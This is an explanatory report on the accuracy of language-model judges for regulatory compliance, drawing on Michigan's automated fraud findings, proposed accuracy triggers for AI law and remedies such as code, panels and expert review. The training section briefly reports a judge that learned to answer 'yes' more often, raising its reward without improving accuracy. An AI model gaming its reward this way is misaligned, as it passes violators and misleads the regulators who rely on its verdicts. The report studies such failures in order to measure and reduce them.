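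| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, that is about 44,000 reversed findings out of 62,784, or 70%. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

The 85% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest claims that were flagged. If the program had examined 3.4 million honest claims, for example, the roughly 34,000 wrong flags would be a false-alarm rate of only 1%. An agency that looked only at that rate could have thought the program was working well.

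The program's precision was about 15%, almost the same as the judge's in the 10,000-file example. Under the cost rule, this level of precision justifies automatic penalties only if missing a case of fraud is more than five times as bad as punishing an innocent person.

Many of the errors came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had been involved, and the agency had averaged wages in 72% of them. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives $500 for each of the 13 weeks, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

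Human involvement did not prevent this mistake. Findings that went to an investigator held up more often than those the program made alone, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But an investigator who relies on the same averaged wages as the program will probably reach the same wrong conclusion, so someone who reviews a judge's flags needs to check the evidence itself. In 15% of the interim reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant, and in another 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after the original decision.

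The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also made findings of fraud without establishing that people had both received too much money and intended to deceive, as fraud requires. The agency says that in most of the cases reversed in the full review, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Calculating the overpayment more accurately would not have fixed those cases, because reviewers had to assess intent separately.

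Some of the reversed fraud findings may have been correct. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many employers were slow to do. If the agency could no longer prove fraud, that was still a good reason to reverse a finding that carried a penalty.

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and left them to trained staff. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they reviewed. This is a rough human baseline at best, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case, they often present new facts at the hearing, and the program may have made some of the decisions before the change. The reversal rate is still a reason for a regulator to measure its staff's error rate before deciding how accurate a language model judge has to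 be.

### Laws that wait for accurate software

One proposal would write an accuracy requirement for automated checking into law. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that some AI regulations should have an "automatability trigger", meaning they take effect only once software can do most of the work of complying with them. The aim is to avoid burdening companies too early while committing the government to regulate later.

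One example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million to train and could either make a person without advanced training at least 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen or halve the cost of doing so. Testing for this now takes a lot of work by human experts, which a small company might not be able to afford.

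The law would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could decide whether a model was covered. The system would have to keep its false-positive and false-negative rates to at most 1% each, cost no more than $10,000 per evaluation, be available to every company on fair terms and produce a summary that people could review. A false positive is a harmless model that the system classifies as covered, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it clears. All the numbers are placeholders for legislators to change.

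The 1% limits apply to the whole decision, so the individual checks have to be more accurate. A model is covered if it either raises the chance of success or lowers the cost. A mistaken yes on either question is enough to cover a model that met the price condition, so each question would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5% to keep the total within 1%. If legislators used the same limit for a rule with 20 requirements that all had to be met, each check would need a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

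It would also be hard to show that a system met the limits. By the rule of three, it would have to classify about 300 covered models and 300 others without a mistake. There may be far fewer than 300 models that can help an untrained person make a pathogen, and it would be unwise to build them for a test. The Secretary would probably have to rely on artificial cases or accept much weaker evidence about false negatives.

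Even if a system had error rates of 1%, half of its positive findings would be wrong if only 1% of the models it examined were covered by the regulation. Unless a person reviewed each positive finding, half of the companies the system told to seek permission would not need it.

Setting the same limit for false positives and false negatives makes little sense for this law. Clearing a model that can help someone make a pathogen could lead to many deaths, while wrongly flagging a harmless one might delay its export by a few weeks. Because the first error could do so much more harm, the system should flag a model even when the probability that it is dangerous is very low. Legislators could allow a false-positive rate of 5% or 10%, with prompt human review, in return for a much lower false-negative rate.

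Stricter limits on error rates also delay when the law takes effect. Until a system meets them, the law doesn't stop any dangerous model from being exported. Using a system that misses 5% of dangerous models might therefore be better than waiting for one that misses 1%. The fairest comparison is with the human experts who would otherwise do the testing. If they also miss 5%, a 1% limit delays the law until software is much better than they are.

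O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities might arrive before the software that can test for them. They expect less capable AI to pose less risk on the whole. This is plausible, but it does not help if one model acquires dangerous capabilities in biology before another can reliably evaluate it. In a shorter article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), they also point out that nothing in their example forces the Secretary to make the determination. An administration opposed to regulation could leave the law dormant even after a suitable system existed.

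O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that a company that properly uses approved compliance software might face fewer inspections, or that courts might presume it had complied unless someone proved otherwise. For these uses, the false-pass rate matters most, because a mistaken pass would hide the violation and protect the company from a later challenge. They would deny this protection to companies that mislead or manipulate the software. A regulator would therefore have to test the software on documents from companies that were trying to fool it, since error rates from honest documents would be a poor guide to how often such a company could get a pass.

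## What reduces the errors?

Most remedies reduce one kind of error but leave the other unchanged or increase it. Either replacing the judge with code or polling several judges can reduce both, but code suits only some requirements, and different judges tend to make the same mistakes.

| Remedy | False alarms | False passes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use exact code instead of a judge | Fall | Fall, except for violations the code does not look for | Writing the code and checking it against the law |
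| List what should be there, then look for each item | Can fall | Fall | Extra model calls |
| Re-examine failed checks | Fall | Rise | A few extra calls |
| Re-examine passed checks | Rise | Fall | Many extra calls |
| Take a majority of several judges | Fall | Fall | Several times as many calls |
| Soften the all-or-nothing rule | Fall | Rise | Excusing some real breaches |
| Have experts review failed checks | Fall | Hardly change | Experts' time |
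| Have experts review a sample of passes | Do not change | Fall only in the sample | Experts' time |

### Exact code

Code that compares two dates gives the same answer every time, and that answer is correct if the dates are correct. In the example of 10,000 files with 20 checks each, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check flagged 9.5% of compliant files. If code handled ten of the checks without error, the share would fall to 4.9%.

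Code finds only the kinds of fault its author wrote it to find. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a program that applies eight fixed rules to records of AI agents at work. The program caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types. Mishra and colleagues, who replaced a judge that reported too many violations with code, accept that the code may miss violations that a better judge would find.

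Code can handle the logic that connects legal duties, even though few of them reduce to arithmetic. Kim and colleagues' system, Code-as-Auditor, turns each provision of a law into a short program that specifies when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how it affects other provisions, for example through an exception that removes the need for consent. The programs form a decision tree. If a provision does not apply, the system skips it and everything below it. It reports a violation only when a provision applies and the company has not complied, which guards against enforcing a conditional duty that nothing has triggered. The language model only has to answer narrow factual questions about the case.

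GPT-5 wrote the programs. A model then scored each one on five points, including whether it reflected the exceptions in the law, and the system revised it. Results improved for about ten rounds and then got worse. By round 14, the F1 score on South Korea's privacy law had dropped by 16 points.

The small model Qwen2.5-7B answered the factual questions. The table compares this system's results with those from asking the same model directly. Kim and colleagues report recall and F1, and the precision figures are calculated from those.

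| Law | Method | Violations found | Precision of flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Direct question | 96.0% | 30% | 46.0% |
| EU AI Act | Code-as-Auditor | 84.5% | 98% | 90.7% |
| GDPR (EU data protection) | Direct question | 72.8% | 31% | 43.5% |
| GDPR (EU data protection) | Code-as-Auditor | 74.7% | 52% | 61.2% |
| South Korean privacy law | Direct question | 87.5% | 18% | 29.4% |
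| South Korean privacy law | Code-as-Auditor | 80.0% | 42% | 55.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Under the AI Act, the share of violations missed rose from 4% to 15.5%. This may be partly because the system resolves missing facts in the company's favour.

A small model answering directly is also easy to beat, since three of four other methods that translate the law into symbols did so on all three laws. Code-as-Auditor beat the best of the four by 3.1 points of F1 on the AI Act, 3.4 on the GDPR and 12.3 on the Korean law. On two American tasks, about telemarketing rules and tax law, it scored 92.0% and 82.7%, compared with 90.7% and 81.3% for the best large model on each and 44.6% and 40.3% for Qwen alone. The method therefore helps a small model much more than a strong one.

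Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their revision loop checks whether the code is well formed, not whether it preserves the statute's meaning. If the code leaves out an exception, it will wrongly fail every company that relies on that exception. But lawyers can find such a mistake by reading the code once, which is much less work than reading thousands of verdicts.

### Looking for what is missing

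Many violations are omissions, such as leaving a required warning out of a notice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested judges on AI-written notes of medical consultations, pairing each flawed note with a version without the flaw. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time. When it was a missing fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). Rewording the prompt and adding votes did not solve the problem.

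Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge asked "is anything missing?" has no text to examine. They propose listing the facts established in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note. Two versions of this method still missed most of the notes with omissions. A system that did it in separate steps caught 24.6% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost.

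For the data-loss rule, the judge could list every kind of data that the incident log records as lost and look for each in the notice. That should work better than asking the judge whether the notice is complete.

### A second look at failed checks

A cheap way to reduce false alarms is to re-examine only the checks that the judge failed. Suppose the second look reverses a share u of the false alarms, and also wrongly reverses a share v of the correctly reported violations. Then:

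new false-alarm rate = a × (1 − u)

new false-pass rate = b + (1 − b) × v

Rechecking only the files that failed cannot lower the false-pass rate, because files that passed are not reviewed again. In the example of 10,000 files, the first review wrongly failed 0.5% of compliant files and wrongly passed 10% of non-compliant ones. If the second review overturns 80% of the wrong failures and 10% of the correct ones, the false-fail rate falls to 0.1% and the false-pass rate rises to 19%.

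| | False flags | Real flags | Precision | Violators passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 935 | 182 | 16% | 18 |
| Second look at failed checks | 194 | 163 | 46% | 37 |

Whether the second look is an improvement depends on what the regulator does with each flag. At the earlier prices of €100 for a human review and €5,000 for the harm from a missed violation, it saves about €76,000 in reviews but allows about €95,000 more harm, so a regulator that reviews every flag would do better without it. If every flag led automatically to a fine and each wrongful fine cost €20,000, the second look would prevent almost €15 million of losses. Even then, its precision of 46% would be well below the 80% needed to justify automatic fines at those prices.

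An 80% reversal rate is also optimistic if the same model does the rechecking. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, so asking it again would confirm most of its mistakes. Fox and colleagues had 299 flags re-examined, and 79 were reversed. The second look made no measurable net difference but accounted for 32% of the marginal cost per note.

Checking accepted work a second time catches more failures but also rejects some correct work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) added a final check to 229 retail tasks carried out by AI agents. The check reduced the number of failed tasks counted as successes from 131 to 48, but it also rejected 16 of the 92 tasks that the agents had completed correctly.

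### Training a better judge

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) improves the judge itself through training. The judge explains its verdict on each requirement, and a copy of the judge scores the explanation from 0 to 4. Training rewards high-scoring explanations, so the only human labels it needs are for a set of 100 human-checked examples used to decide when to stop.

The table gives the share of cases in which the judge got every check right.

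| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Hard rules, about 2.5 per case | 33.1% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Hard rules, about 2.5 per case | 54.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Professional work, about 29 rules per case | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Professional work, about 29 rules per case | 4.2% | 6.9% |

The gain is large on short lists of rules. On long lists, accuracy on individual rules rose from 74.9% to 76.4%, and even the better judge made at least one mistake in 93% of cases. Some of these mistakes would not change an all-or-nothing verdict, because the case would fail anyway.

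Training can also make a judge worse. When the copy answered yes or no instead of giving a score, the model learned to answer "yes" more often, which in compliance checking means more false passes. Its reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while its accuracy stayed at 73%. When training went on too long, the 9B model kept improving on the hard rules, but its accuracy on the full set of rules fell from 95.3% to 89.7%, below its level before training. Liu and colleagues do not report false alarms and false passes separately, so a regulator would have to measure both before using such a judge.

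### Panels of judges

Suppose three judges each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and a false-pass rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. The panel's error rates depend on how many votes it takes to report a violation.

| Votes needed to report a violation | False-alarm rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
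| All three | 0.01% | 27.1% |

A majority lowers both error rates. With 20 checks, a single judge would fail 64% of compliant companies and the majority only 14%.

Real panels gain much less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items. With independent errors, it would have been right on about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions it beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. (Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors are open to dispute.)

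A standard formula converts n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where r is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In Kohli's study, the correlation between judges' errors (r) was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges cannot raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, but would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. Adding weaker models with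 different errors made the panel less accurate.

Even a different kind of model may not help. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev, the "decision model" that searched the Texas crash reports and writes no reasoning. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors on graded scales, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Human raters had also disagreed about most of the items behind Jev's confident errors, so the models may share an interpretation that differs from the label. Either way, a second model would probably confirm the first model's verdict on a company under inspection.

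Repeated votes from one model have also had mixed results. Peng and colleagues found gains of up to 4.5 points. In *Autorubric*, a paper on a software framework for judging with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that three or five votes raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4 nano's by 2 to 4 points. A regulator should therefore test a panel against its best single member on expert-labelled files before paying for the extra calls.

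### Vote on the parts or on the whole?

A panel can vote on each requirement and then combine the results, or each judge can reach an overall verdict and the panel can vote on those verdicts. The order can change the outcome. Suppose three judges check whether the retailer sent its notices on time and gave adequate advice.

| | On time? | Adequate advice? | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Met | Met | Pass |
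| Judge B | Met | Not met | Fail |
| Judge C | Not met | Met | Fail |
| **Majority** | **Met** | **Met** | **Fail** |

A majority finds each requirement met, so the retailer passes if the panel votes on each requirement separately, even though a majority also finds that the retailer failed overall. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The same problem arises when several human judges decide a case that depends on more than one issue.

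Under the all-or-nothing rule, voting on each requirement separately is never stricter than voting on the whole file. If most judges pass the whole file, those judges have found every requirement met, so the file also passes the vote on each requirement. But as the example shows, a file can pass the vote on every requirement even when most judges fail it as a whole.

The table gives the results for ten requirements and three judges with independent errors, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a false-pass rate of 30%.

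| Share of files that pass | One judge | Vote on parts, then combine | Combine, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant files | 60% | 93% | 65% |
| Files with one violation | 19% | 20% | 9% |

**Voting on the parts of a rule is better than voting on overall verdicts when false alarms are the main problem.** Scattered false alarms rarely win a majority on any one requirement. Voting on overall verdicts catches more violators, but partly because some panel members fail them over requirements they met. It can also fail a company even if most of the panel didn't find the same breach, which would be hard to defend on appeal. The effect reverses for a rule that a company can satisfy in any one of several ways, such as a list of exemptions, and voting on the parts is then never the more lenient method.

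### Softening the all-or-nothing rule

Another option is to keep the judge's verdicts but combine them differently. *Autorubric* lets users weight each criterion. Suppose the four data-loss requirements have weights of 4 for written notice, 3 for the deadline, 2 for the kinds of data and 1 for advice, and a company needs 9 points out of 10. A false alarm about advice no longer makes a company fail, but giving advice also becomes optional, because a company that gives none can still pass. Regulators can reasonably use severity to set penalties or choose which cases to investigate first, but using it to decide compliance lets companies make up for one breach by meeting other duties.

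Fewer compliant files fail by mistake if only some requirements are mandatory. If the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.5% per requirement, false alarms fail 9.5% of compliant files when all 20 requirements are mandatory, but 2.5% when five are. The law may already distinguish essential duties from minor ones. If it does not, the inspector has created a distinction that the legislature did not make. Another option is to let a file pass with one failure on any requirement. This let most of the correct reports pass in the study by Asgari and colleagues, but it also lets a company choose one requirement to breach.

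Uncertainty weighting reduces the influence of verdicts that the judge is unsure about. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, put each criterion to the judge in six differently worded prompts and take the majority answer. They measure the gap between the share of "yes" answers and that majority answer. If five of the six answers are "yes", the gap is 1/6. They then compare it with the gaps between the judge's answers and the correct ones on about 2,000 labelled examples:

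weight = (1 + number of examples with at least as large a gap) / (number of examples + 1)

This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to set limits on future ones without assuming that errors follow a particular pattern. If the new cases resemble the labelled ones, the chance that a verdict is both correct and given a weight of 5% or less is at most 5%.

In tests with three judges and five benchmarks, the method improved accuracy at choosing the better of two answers by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points over equal weights. Pan and colleagues did not test it on compliance. The guarantee also doesn't cover confident mistakes. If all six answers agree, the gap is zero and the weight is always 1, even if all six are wrong.

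The legal objection is that a duty would count for less because it is hard for a language model to assess. A duty to meet a deadline would keep nearly its full weight, while a duty to give "adequate advice" would lose much of its weight. It makes more sense to treat a low weight as a reason to ask a person to assess the duty.

### Sending the right checks to experts

Experts can cover far more cases if they review only the failed checks. In the example of 10,000 files, the judge fails about 1,180 of 200,000 checks, or 0.6%. If experts reviewed only those and were always right, no compliant company would fail. However, 20 violators would pass instead of 18, because two had failed only through a false alarm on another requirement. When there are too many failed checks to review, experts should start with those where a single failure determines the verdict. Attributing blame to each check, as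 Asgari and colleagues do, can show which questions most need review.

Experts could also review the verdicts the judge is least sure of. Kohli describes *Trust or Escalate*, a method that uses one model's confidence to decide when to involve a person and provides guarantees about the result. The method works well only if confidence predicts accuracy well. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's correct and incorrect verdicts on seven sets of graded criteria. On six of them, the correct verdict had the higher confidence only 57% to 70% of the time, and on the seventh, confidence didn't predict accuracy at all. Sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to another language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge when the second model was one of the cheaper ones. However, on most of the test sets, this approach matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

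Letting a judge answer "cannot assess" is a more direct way to flag cases that need help. *Autorubric* can then skip the criterion, give it no credit or partial credit, or count it as failed. Skipping it would be dangerous in compliance checking because a company could avoid a duty by withholding the evidence. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) applied a bank's 36 rules to 11 applications. The model mostly reported missing information when a rule referred to another document it could not access. In such cases, someone should fetch the document before anyone decides.

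*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) found that 76% of automated checks needed no human intervention, because the result was either correct or obviously wrong. This figure may overstate how much work experts can skip, because people established it by looking at the results. A working system would have to predict which checks needed no intervention, and its confident mistakes would look the same as its correct answers.

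For this reason, experts also need to review some of the passes. In the bank study, the researchers discussed only selected findings with an expert, so nobody knows how many violations the model missed. In the earlier example, a simple risk score placed 15 of the 18 missed violators among 883 passed files. Reviewing all 883 would cost €88,300 and prevent €75,000 of harm, so it is not quite worthwhile on its own. Reviewing a random sample of those files would cost less and show whether the judge was missing more violations than expected. The sample should include files that the judge passed with high confidence, because a second model is most likely to repeat the mistakes among them.
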